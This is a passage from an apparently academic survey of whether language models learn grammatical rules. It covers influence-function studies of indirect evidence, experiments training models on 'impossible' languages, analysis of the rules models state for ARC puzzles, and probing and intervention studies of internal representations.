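Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help and then remove them to check. Dai and colleagues avoided this guesswork by using influence functions to search for helpful sentences. These functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its behaviour would change if one sentence were missing from its training data.

The method needs a measure of preference that changes smoothly. Accuracy is unsuitable because it stays the same until the model switches from one sentence of a pair to the other. Dai and colleagues instead used a loss, which is lower when the model prefers the grammatical sentence more strongly:

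loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Here m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The loss is 0.007 if m is 5, 0.69 if m is 0 and 2.13 if m is −2. Most of the total loss therefore comes from pairs on which the model has a weak or wrong preference. The effect of leaving out one training sentence is approximately:

change in loss ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g

N is the number of training sentences. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The list g contains the sensitivity of the model's prediction of the training sentence to each parameter, and q contains the same sensitivities for the loss on the grammatical pairs. If the adjustments that make the sentence more probable also strengthen the preference, g and q point in similar directions, and leaving the sentence out should increase the loss on the pairs. H describes how quickly the overall training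 error rises as the parameters move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to adjustments that raise this error only slightly.

Calculating H exactly would take too long for a neural network, so Dai and colleagues approximated it. They also rescaled the results to stop sentences with unusually large values of g from dominating, and used them only to rank the sentences.

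The researchers ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena and set aside those that the filters counted as direct evidence. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model from the same starting point. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They did this with five models and tested them on pairs that were not used in the ranking.

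Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon and every model. The average extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. These are the results for four of the phenomena:

| Example | Full text | Random sentences removed | Selected sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl cures those / that horses. | 94% | 94% | 86% |
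| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear. | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain. | 82% | 84% | 42% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen. | 55% | 51% | 6% |

Lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the largest losses, because a model that only lacked knowledge of a construction would guess and score about 50%. A score of 6% means that the model consistently preferred the wrong sentence. The selected sentences may have been counteracting another bias towards the wrong version of that template. On the seven phenomena where models scored above 85% after the random removal, the extra loss was only 3.2 to 11.7 points.

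The selected sentences were specific to their phenomenon. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points. Shared vocabulary mattered little, since removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test usually had little effect.

The selected sentences tended to share grammatical structure with the construction. For example, one phenomenon concerns sentences like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". Its filter checks for a word like "themselves" whose verb has a subject, and for a relative clause inside that subject. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has the first feature but not the second, and was among the sentences selected for all five models.

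For 11 of the 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues could compare how many of the filter's structural conditions the selected and random sentences met. The selected sentences met more, by a median factor of 4.7. This fits the idea that models learn a construction partly from similar ones.

However, some of the indirect evidence looks rather direct. The sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns only because "products" was not on the filter's list of nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the selected sentences by hand, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

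They were also surprised to find that removing direct evidence lowered accuracy less than removing indirect evidence. After they deleted 60,000 sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb, accuracy on sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" was still 90%. But the deleted sentences were a random 13% of the direct evidence for that phenomenon, whereas the indirect sentences were the most influential ones available. The comparison therefore doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general.

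Although these models had only 67 million parameters, retraining them took about 5,700 hours of computing on specialised chips. Larger models may rely on different sentences. Dai and colleagues cite one study in which training data affected small and large models in similar ways, and another in which the sentences that most influenced larger models shared fewer words with the test.

### Constructions that models fail to learn

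Most of these experiments used Wikipedia or other writing for adults, which is unlike what children hear. Yang and colleagues made training texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech, and removed the direct evidence for four phenomena that linguists have used in the argument about children. Besides yes-or-no questions, they tested:

- Islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from, as in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
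- Binding, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", where "himself" would be wrong.
- "Wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table compares transformers with 5-gram models trained on the same filtered text:

| | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | 5-gram, 10 million words | 5-gram, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
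| Questions | 56% | 54% | 61% | 57% |
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 58% | 61% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 45% | 43% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 77% | 75% |

The transformers scored significantly above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical rules from indirect evidence alone. The 5-gram baseline weakens this conclusion for questions, where it did better than the transformers, and for "wanna" at 10 million words, where the two were almost equal. The results for islands and binding are more persuasive, because the transformers did better than the 5-gram models and improved with more text.

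Putting the direct evidence back at its natural rate did not consistently help. With 50 million words, accuracy on questions was 54% with or without it. Filtering left accuracy unchanged here because the models had hardly learned the rule even from the full text. A small effect of filtering is evidence of generalisation only if the model trained on the full text does well.

Children seem to learn faster than the transformers. In one study, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at age six, whereas the transformers reached 73% with 100 million words, more than most children have heard by age six. The comparison is rough, since the children did different tasks from the models. Yang and colleagues tried giving small models biases that might help, such as an early preference for nearby words, which faded during training. These biases improved general grammar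 scores but did not consistently help with the four phenomena.

GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the same test, so a language model can learn these contrasts. Its success doesn't affect the argument about children, because it was trained on far more text than any child encounters, and that text included the direct evidence.

Even models trained on unfiltered text can miss constructions. Yang and colleagues cite work by Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir, who found that language models missed exceptions to the island rules. One exception is the parasitic gap, as in "Which report did you file without reading?", where "which report" is the object of both "file" and "reading". Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miyu Oba and colleagues, who found only weak generalisation from indirect evidence.

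Such failures do not show that the text lacks the necessary evidence, because a different learner might make better use of the same sentences, as Hobbs and McCoy's transformers did with ambiguous data on agreement. Defending the argument about children would require showing that no general learning method could succeed with the speech they hear, which can't be done by testing a few kinds of network.

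## Whether a model learns unnatural languages as easily

A more drastic experiment than filtering sentences out of the training text is to replace the whole language with one that no community speaks. A model trained on English may share English speakers' preferences because it generalises as they do, or because it would have absorbed any pattern in its training text. Both explanations predict that it will learn English well, so training it on English can't distinguish them. Training it on a language that people could not learn might distinguish them, because a model with human-like biases should struggle with that language and a model that absorbs any pattern should not.

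In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They cited one experiment, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that an older type of network could learn agreement even in partly reversed sentences.

### One sentence in several languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, put the claim to a larger test. They took a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child encounters and transformed every sentence by a fixed recipe. They then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each transformed text, with five runs per language. These are some of their versions of one sentence:

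| Language | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle: a new order every time | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle: one order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle: one order within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd: every second token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
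| Partial reversal: backwards after a marker | He cleans his very messy books **R** . lf he |
| Marker after the verb (for comparison) | He clean **S** his very messy bookshelf. |
| Marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf **S**. |

GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, so its pieces end up separated. The marker **S** replaces the ending of a singular verb, and **R** shows where a reversal starts. The normal text compared with the reversals also contains **R** at random points, so the marker's unpredictable position affects both.

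The researchers measured learning by perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average surprisal per token)

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Each model is tested at intervals during training on new sentences in its own language. The resulting learning curve shows how fast perplexity falls and how low it gets.

All of these transformations except the random shuffle are reversible, so a perfect learner would give a transformed sentence the same probability as the original. For the reversible ones, any gap in perplexity must come from the learner or from too little training. A random shuffle can put nine different tokens in any of 362,880 orders, and no learner can predict which one will come up. That alone could make the perplexity of a nine-token sentence up to about four times as high, so a poor score on this language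 is weak evidence about a model's biases.

### Distance between words

Every transformed language had a higher perplexity than its comparison language, but the gaps varied widely. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. The reversed languages were close to normal English, and the marker languages were closer still, so Kallini and colleagues examined the markers separately. Models gave the marker a higher probability when it came directly after the verb than when it came four words later, although they also learned to predict it in the later position.

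The favoured explanation is information locality, which means that words that help predict each other tend to appear close together. It fits the results well because reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words next to each other, while shuffling separates them.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was than in the matching normal language:

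| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words later | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on grammatical structure and more on meaning, which lets them master impossible languages. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they only had to learn to undo a transformation, which is easier than learning a scrambled language from scratch. Size also made little difference among most of the Qwen models. The gap for the fixed shuffle was 21.8% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 22.5% in the one with 7 billion,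 and it fell only in the one with 14 billion. A large model trained from scratch on shuffled text might struggle as GPT-2 did.

### Twelve languages, then nine

English could be a special case. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages, with three runs each. For 11 of the languages, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed versions throughout training. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant.

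Ziv, Lan and Chemla came to the opposite conclusion in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (October 2025). They compared how easily GPT-2 learned nine languages and six altered versions of each, which made 54 comparisons. The real language was easier on average in only 28 of them, about what would be expected by chance (p = 0.892). They found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, and infer that GPT-2 lacks the biases that shape human languages.

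The result depended on the type of change. When they swapped neighbouring tokens, the real language was easier in eight of nine cases, much as in the earlier study. When they reversed whole sentences, or swapped only the first and third tokens, the real language was easier in just two of nine. Neither change should make much difference to a learner that is sensitive to the distance between tokens. The two studies' results differ for full reversal, which Yang and colleagues found harder in every language. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, a 2026 study with one run per language, also found reversed English much harder, with a final loss (average surprisal) of 1.81 against 0.83 for normal English.

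Differences in method may be responsible. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently and did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Their reported computing time also implies that they ran each language only once, and counting only the direction of each difference gives small differences the same weight as large ones. They accept that their choices could have affected the learning curves, but reply that a measure of human-like learning shouldn't be so sensitive to them. That is a fair objection to using learning curves to explain why some languages don't exist.

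Both studies also compared every real language with every altered one, and the real language was not always easier. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. This seems a less useful test, because children learn Russian despite its higher perplexity, and perplexity also depends on how a language builds its words and how the software divides them.

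### Slower or worse

"As easily" can mean as quickly or as well. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, distinguished between these using artificial languages of six symbols. They generated several sequences and interleaved them, taking one symbol from each in turn. With three sequences, the nearest symbol that helps predict the next one is three places back. For comparison, they also joined the same sequences end to end.

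GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible loss on every language, even when the nearest clue was nine places back, but it generally took longer to get there when the clue was farther away. By contrast, another 2025 study, *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, had found that models ended up worse at languages whose nearby symbols were less informative. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that natural text may contain too few examples of long-distance patterns, whereas their own languages contained plenty.

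A model that fills gaps using the words on both sides learned the scattered languages as easily as the others, so the bias may come from predicting text in order, which people also have to do when they listen.

### Rare word orders

Word orders that are rare or unknown, but not obviously unlearnable, make a subtler test than shuffling. Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses. Perplexity did not distinguish these from attested orders, but a separate test of generalisation favoured the attested ones.

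*What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) used 96 artificial languages that differed in seven choices, such as whether the verb comes before its object. It correlated each language's perplexity with how common its word order is in the world. A negative correlation means common orders are easier for the model. The correlation was −0.43 for a simple recurrent network tested on sentences longer than any in training.

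The researchers then trained the same kinds of model on short sentences first, to roughly imitate childhood. The correlation on the longest sentences weakened to −0.20. On slightly shorter ones, it went from −0.17 to +0.21, so common word orders were now harder for the network. The results for transformers changed less. A preference for human-like word orders can therefore depend on the sequence of the training sentences as well as the network's design.

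### Do these results falsify anything?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think a model's successes at learning unnatural languages matter far more than its failures. If a model can learn a language that people cannot, it is wrong as a model of human language. They dismiss the hardest languages as unfair tests because a random shuffle has no structure to learn, and a fixed shuffle is a collection of different languages, one for each sentence length. They add that every learning method must do badly on some data, so finding a language that GPT-2 learns poorly proves little.

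The objection works against the random shuffle and, to some extent, the fixed one. It works less well against local shuffles, which apply one simple rule to sentences of every length and were still harder to learn than English. It also matters *which* data a learner does badly on, and it was not mathematically inevitable that GPT-2 would have trouble when related words move apart.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend the experiments, which they both worked on. They see the model's biases as soft preferences that partly match the structure of language and may be useful for other tasks. They don't claim that models share every human bias, and they think a model can be informative even if it learns impossible languages. So even if Bowers and Mitchell are right that GPT-2 is not a complete model of a human learner, that doesn't refute Futrell and Mahowald.

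Futrell and Mahowald also question whether people fail to learn unnatural languages. They cite a 2003 experiment in which adults learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, who consider language models useless for linguistics, cite the same experiment in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) as evidence that people do treat impossible languages differently, because activity in a brain network involved in grammar differed between the two kinds of rule. The two readings are compatible if adults can solve such a task as a puzzle, without the abilities they use for language. In that case, speed and accuracy of learning, which are mainly what experiments on models measure, would not distinguish possible from impossible languages in people.

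### Counting and constituents

Linguists' favourite example of an impossible rule is one that counts words. Human languages instead use constituents, groups of words that act as a unit, such as "his very messy bookshelf". Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the marker experiment never set the two against each other. One language put the marker next to the verb and the other put it four words away, so the second was at a disadvantage because of distance, whatever rule it used. He proposes comparing sentences like these:

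| Four words after the verb | After the verb's object |
|---|---|
| He clean his very messy bookshelf **S** | He clean his very messy bookshelf **S** |
| He clean it with a big **S** red broom | He clean it **S** with a big red broom |

Here both rules can separate the marker from the verb, but only the second follows the structure of the sentence. The average distance would still need matching, since "it" is a very short object. Hunter admits that generating such sentences automatically would be difficult.

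Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, welcome Hunter's pairs as new material for testing. That is sensible, but it doesn't resolve his criticism. The marker experiment shows a preference for short distances, but not for constituents over counting. His objection doesn't apply to the shuffled languages.

### Is "impossible" clear enough to test?

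Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, doubt that anyone can rank languages by how impossible they are. They ask why a shuffled sentence should count as more impossible than a reversed one, and note that nobody has checked the ranking with people. There is little human evidence in general. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that one of the main studies tested a single person, a gifted language learner. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes this person being taught an invented language called Epun. Kallini and Potts add that raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical.

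Researchers can still start with clear cases, as Kallini and Potts recommend, and use them to improve the models before turning to doubtful cases. But the clearest cases, such as random word order, are the least informative.

In their own experiment, Leivada and colleagues used "impossible" differently, to describe single sentences that break a rule of English. They took 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". If probability tracked grammar, "water cold" should have caused the largest rise in surprisal. Nonsensical endings such as "cold laptops" caused a larger rise in all eight models. In seven of them, the rise for merely strange endings such as "cold tears" did not differ significantly from the rise for ungrammatical ones.

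This result shows that high surprisal does not identify what is wrong with a sentence. The result is weaker evidence about whether models know the grammar. Under Hu and colleagues' account of string probability, "cold laptops" is improbable because hardly anyone wants to express that message, while "water cold" is improbable because it garbles a common one. The models had also learned from several languages, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that adjectives follow nouns in some of these, including Spanish.

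### Where a preference comes from

If GPT-2 learned reversed English exactly as well as English, its preference for "The keys to the cabinet are" would come more from its training text than from any special aptitude for human language. But it could still apply the head-noun rule perfectly to new English sentences.

The opposite result would not guarantee a general rule either. Models and people may well share a bias towards short distances, yet in "the keys to the cabinet" that bias would favour making the verb agree with "cabinet", the nearest noun, rather than with "keys". Only English test sentences can show whether a model overcomes this bias. A model's biases matter most where the training text leaves the choice between rules open, as in the experiments with filtered text, because the data cannot correct them there.

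## Examining the rule behind a correct choice

In the experiments described so far, researchers infer a model's rule from its choices by varying the test items or the training text. They can also look for the rule more directly by asking the model to state it or inspecting the network while it makes the choice. But a model may not have used the rule it states, and a network may contain information that plays no part in its choices.

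### Asking for the rule

The most detailed evidence on stated rules comes from visual puzzles. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "above and below", with 30 test grids per concept.

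Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave all 480 to three models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to produce both the new grid and the rule in words. In the text version, a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour, and which number went with which colour was arbitrary. The researchers put each rule into one of three classes:

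- **Correct and intended:** it fits the examples and captures the idea the designers had in mind.
- **Correct but unintended:** it fits the examples by means of some other pattern.
- **Incorrect:** it does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver should remove the highest and lowest objects in the grid. The three models' rules fell into three different classes:

| Solver | Stated rule, in brief | Class |
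|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. An unintended rule can also produce the right one. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, put them in ascending order and take the second, or the only one if there was just one. Here is how the two rules compare on some invented rows:

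| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 7 2 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 5 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 3 5 | 3 | 5 |

The third row repeats the second with one colour changed, which should make no difference. Claude's rule gave the right grid on the real puzzle, so the problem would not have shown up in its score.

### Right answers from unintended rules

With text and no ability to run code, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, against 73% for people. The researchers compared all three models' rules in a second setting, in which the models could run Python code. This table shows the classes of the rules that came with right grids:

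| | Right grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Without code, o3's figure was about 32%.

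o3 also got fewer test grids right when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Based on the study's percentages, it was right about 55% of the time in those cases, compared with about 96% when it stated the intended rule. Some gap is inevitable because the intended rule defines the right answer, but the size of this one shows how often a rule that fits a few examples fails on the next.

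Some other shortcuts would go undetected even with more tests of the same kind. In one puzzle, the task is to identify the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the examples and on all of the puzzle's test grids, so only a differently designed puzzle would reveal the shortcut.

When the models saw the puzzles as images, accuracy understated how well they could abstract, whereas it had overstated this with text. With code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The corresponding figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put objects in slightly the wrong place.

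### How fair is the comparison with people?

The gap between o3's 27% and the human 7% depends partly on the human rules that Beger and colleagues could not classify because they were unclear or missing. Leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. The earlier study did not keep people's rules for wrong grids, so nobody can compare those.

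People also saw images, while the models in this comparison saw numbers. A person looking at colours can't sort them by an arbitrary numeric code. We don't know whether people would use such patterns if they had to work from the numbers. The researchers accept this, but they dispute a different claim, that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction, and their evidence doesn't depend on how people would handle numbers.

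They also ran a small test that did not require the model to state a rule. When they replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", the average accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later model, fell from 79% to 65%. The drop is consistent with the model relying on patterns in the numbers, but rows of symbols may also be harder for it to process.

Classifying the rules required judgement, and four researchers who independently classified 192 rules agreed 85% of the time on average. When each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule stayed in the same class across all three attempts for only 54 to 56% of the puzzles. An unintended rule is therefore better seen as a property of one answer than as the model's fixed way of solving that puzzle.

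### Was the stated rule the one the model used?

A model could solve a puzzle in one way and describe another. To check for this, the researchers compared each rule the model described with the grid that came with it, and found the two consistent in over 90% of the cases they examined.

This is good evidence when the grid is wrong, because a strange grid that follows exactly from a strange rule is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is weaker evidence when the grid is right, because more than one rule may give the same answer. For example, the answer 5 for the row "3 5 8" fits both rules in the table above, so it can't show which one Claude used. A minimal pair has the same weakness when two rules both favour the correct sentence. Song and colleagues also found that models' answers about sentences do not reflect their own probabilities, which is another reason for caution, although describing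 a solution is a different task.

A wrong answer can reveal the rule a person or model used without anyone asking them for it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started with a short program that solves an ARC puzzle correctly. A language model suggested small edits to the program, and the researchers kept any edited version that produced exactly the wrong grid a person or model had given. They reproduced about half of people's wrong answers this way, and about half of models'.

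Both groups tended to simplify the rule or adopt one that fitted only some of the examples. On one set of puzzles, the programs that reproduced human errors were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method favours short programs, but when the researchers applied it to correct answers, the programs became only 5% shorter.

The programs are still guesses about what people and models did. Typically, two different programs reproduced the same human error. Because the search starts from the correct program, it could easily miss a rule as different from that program as Gemini's sorting by size and colour number.

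### Newer models and harder tests of a rule

The ConceptARC study did not classify the rules of later models, which now come close to the maximum on the original ARC test. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, examined the rules of five newer models in another way, using 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to do five things with its rule:

- write a program that carries it out
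- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work out a possible starting grid from a finished one

The models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five just 59% of the time. The more telling result is that models often contradicted their own rule after writing a correct program for it, which shows that stating a rule correctly does not guarantee that a model will apply it in the next task.

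On 50 puzzles written for the study, the models passed all five tests only 1 to 8% of the time. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one colleague could produce its output grid. This shows the puzzles are solvable, but not how people would do on the other five tasks.

Another approach is to give more test grids for each puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The eight reasoning models they tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new set, though some models may have seen the original puzzles in training. The best, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63% on the new set. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

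The model may still have had the right rule for some of the 77% of puzzles in which it didn't complete all ten grids. If it knew the rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid, it would complete all ten only 35% of the time. The number of examples also seems to matter. A much smaller network solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles after training on three examples per puzzle, and in 58% after training on 24. Three examples may often fit several rules.

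### Inspecting the network with a probe

Researchers can look inside the network instead of relying on the model's explanation of its choices. At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the numbers contain that information, but the network may not use it.

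In an intervention, researchers test whether a model uses information by changing the numbers that seem to carry it and seeing whether the model's choice changes as they predicted.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, built a probe for grammar. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers then tried it on BLiMP and compared it with each sentence's mean log-probability:

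| | Probe | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| Accuracy on minimal pairs | 80–88% | 75–80% |
| Accuracy on subject-verb agreement pairs | 88–97% | 79–88% |

The first row bears on the dispute about whether models separate good sentences from bad ones. The probe separates them better than probability does, though far from perfectly. Its advantage on pairs is probably slightly exaggerated, because the comparison uses mean log-probability, which does slightly worse on BLiMP than the raw total. On ellipsis, probability did better than the probe in all six models.

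It is still impressive that a probe trained on crudely damaged sentences could detect agreement errors. The probe did worse than sentence probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", so it was not just measuring how probable a sentence is.

But Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so they can't say whether the models use this information when choosing words. A probe may also draw a distinction by combining scattered clues that the network itself never combines. Here, even probes that read only a small random selection of the numbers did fairly well.

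The evidence from puzzles has the same limitation. Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of different puzzles. In up to 73% of comparisons, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were closer together than two that required different operations (chance is 50%). At the same layer, the figure was about 65% for puzzles that shared a concept intended by the designers, such as "inside and outside". The model therefore seems to represent the operation more clearly than the intended concept, but the researchers note that they have not shown it relies on either.

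### Changing the choice between "a" and "an"

English speakers use "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. A word's first letter usually predicts the right choice, but not in "an hour" or "a university". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* used such exceptions to study three small models. The researchers trained a probe on the numbers that represent each word, using only words whose spelling and sound agree. They then tested it on the exceptions, where a rule based on the first letter always fails. Across the three models, the probe was right in 129 of 132 cases.

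The probe had found a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers. The researchers then made 500 invented tokens for each model and varied only their position along this direction:

invented token = base + α × direction

The base is a list of numbers like a real word's, but with this direction removed, and α sets how much of the direction to add back. When a model had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented token, it preferred "a" if α was low and "an" if α was high. The models had never seen these tokens, so they could not have memorised an article for them.

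A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the next word. The researchers found that, in the later layers, its internal state already contained a forecast of that word. Their top five guesses from that state included the word about 90% of the time. Changing the forecast along the same direction switched the model's choice of article in 84 to 90% of cases at the most effective layer.

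These experiments show that the models use the information in the same way for new tokens as for familiar words. They don't show that a model can work out the right article for a new word from its spelling, because the researchers set α themselves. In the original wug test, the children had to work out the right form themselves.

The direction may not represent sound, either. The researchers labelled each word by the article that usually precedes it in Wikipedia. The models could have memorised word by word which ones follow "an", and then applied one general procedure to all of them. That would combine memory with a rule, much as people may do with irregular words.

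When the researchers asked the models directly whether an invented word began with a vowel sound, changing α had little consistent effect on the answer. They interpret this as a gap between using information about sound and reporting it, but the result would also be expected if the direction marked only which article a word takes. In either case, asking the model would not have revealed what controls its choice. The researchers call the behaviour "rule-like" but do not claim that the models contain an explicit rule.

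### One mechanism or several?

Interventions can also test whether a model handles different constructions in the same way. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", so nothing needs to follow the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "I know that the man liked him" has no filler, so the verb needs an object after it. The same relationship between filler and gap appears in "It was the boy that the man liked" and in several other constructions, and many linguists think they all share an underlying structure. A model could get all of them right by learning a separate pattern for each, and minimal pairs alone would not show whether it had done so.

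Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven such constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They searched for a direction that carries the information that a filler is waiting for its gap. They then copied the value along this direction from one sentence to another:

new state = b + (s·a − b·a) a

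Here b is the model's internal state while it processes a sentence without a filler, s is its state at the same point in a sentence with one, and a is the direction, with length 1. The products s·a and b·a measure how far each state lies along a. If they are 3 and 1, the intervention adds two units of a to b and changes nothing else. If the direction carries the right information, the model should now predict a full stop rather than "him" after "liked".

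In the important test, a direction learned from six constructions also changed the model's predictions in the seventh. It had significantly less effect on two controls: subject-verb agreement, and a contrast between verbs that need an object and verbs that don't. The second control involved the same choice between a full stop and "him" but no filler, so the intervention was not just making full stops more likely.

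This is better evidence of a shared rule than a high score on all seven constructions would be. The mechanism for a frequent construction tended to carry over to rarer ones that resembled it, as we would expect if the model learned the rare ones partly from the frequent ones.

However, the sharing was incomplete. Transfer was weaker between sentences about people and sentences about things ("who" and "what"), even within one construction, although that distinction makes no grammatical difference in standard accounts. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also worked less well on two-clause sentences, especially around the first verb. All the sentences came from templates, so the results might differ for ordinary text.

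Boguraev and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed how consistent a mechanism must be to count as a rule. People may also treat these sentences differently depending on the words involved. Someone who expects a rule to apply whether the filler is a person or a thing will conclude that these models have learned only part of the rule. But a model with seven unrelated patterns would not have shown this much transfer.

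## Reward models trained to match human choices

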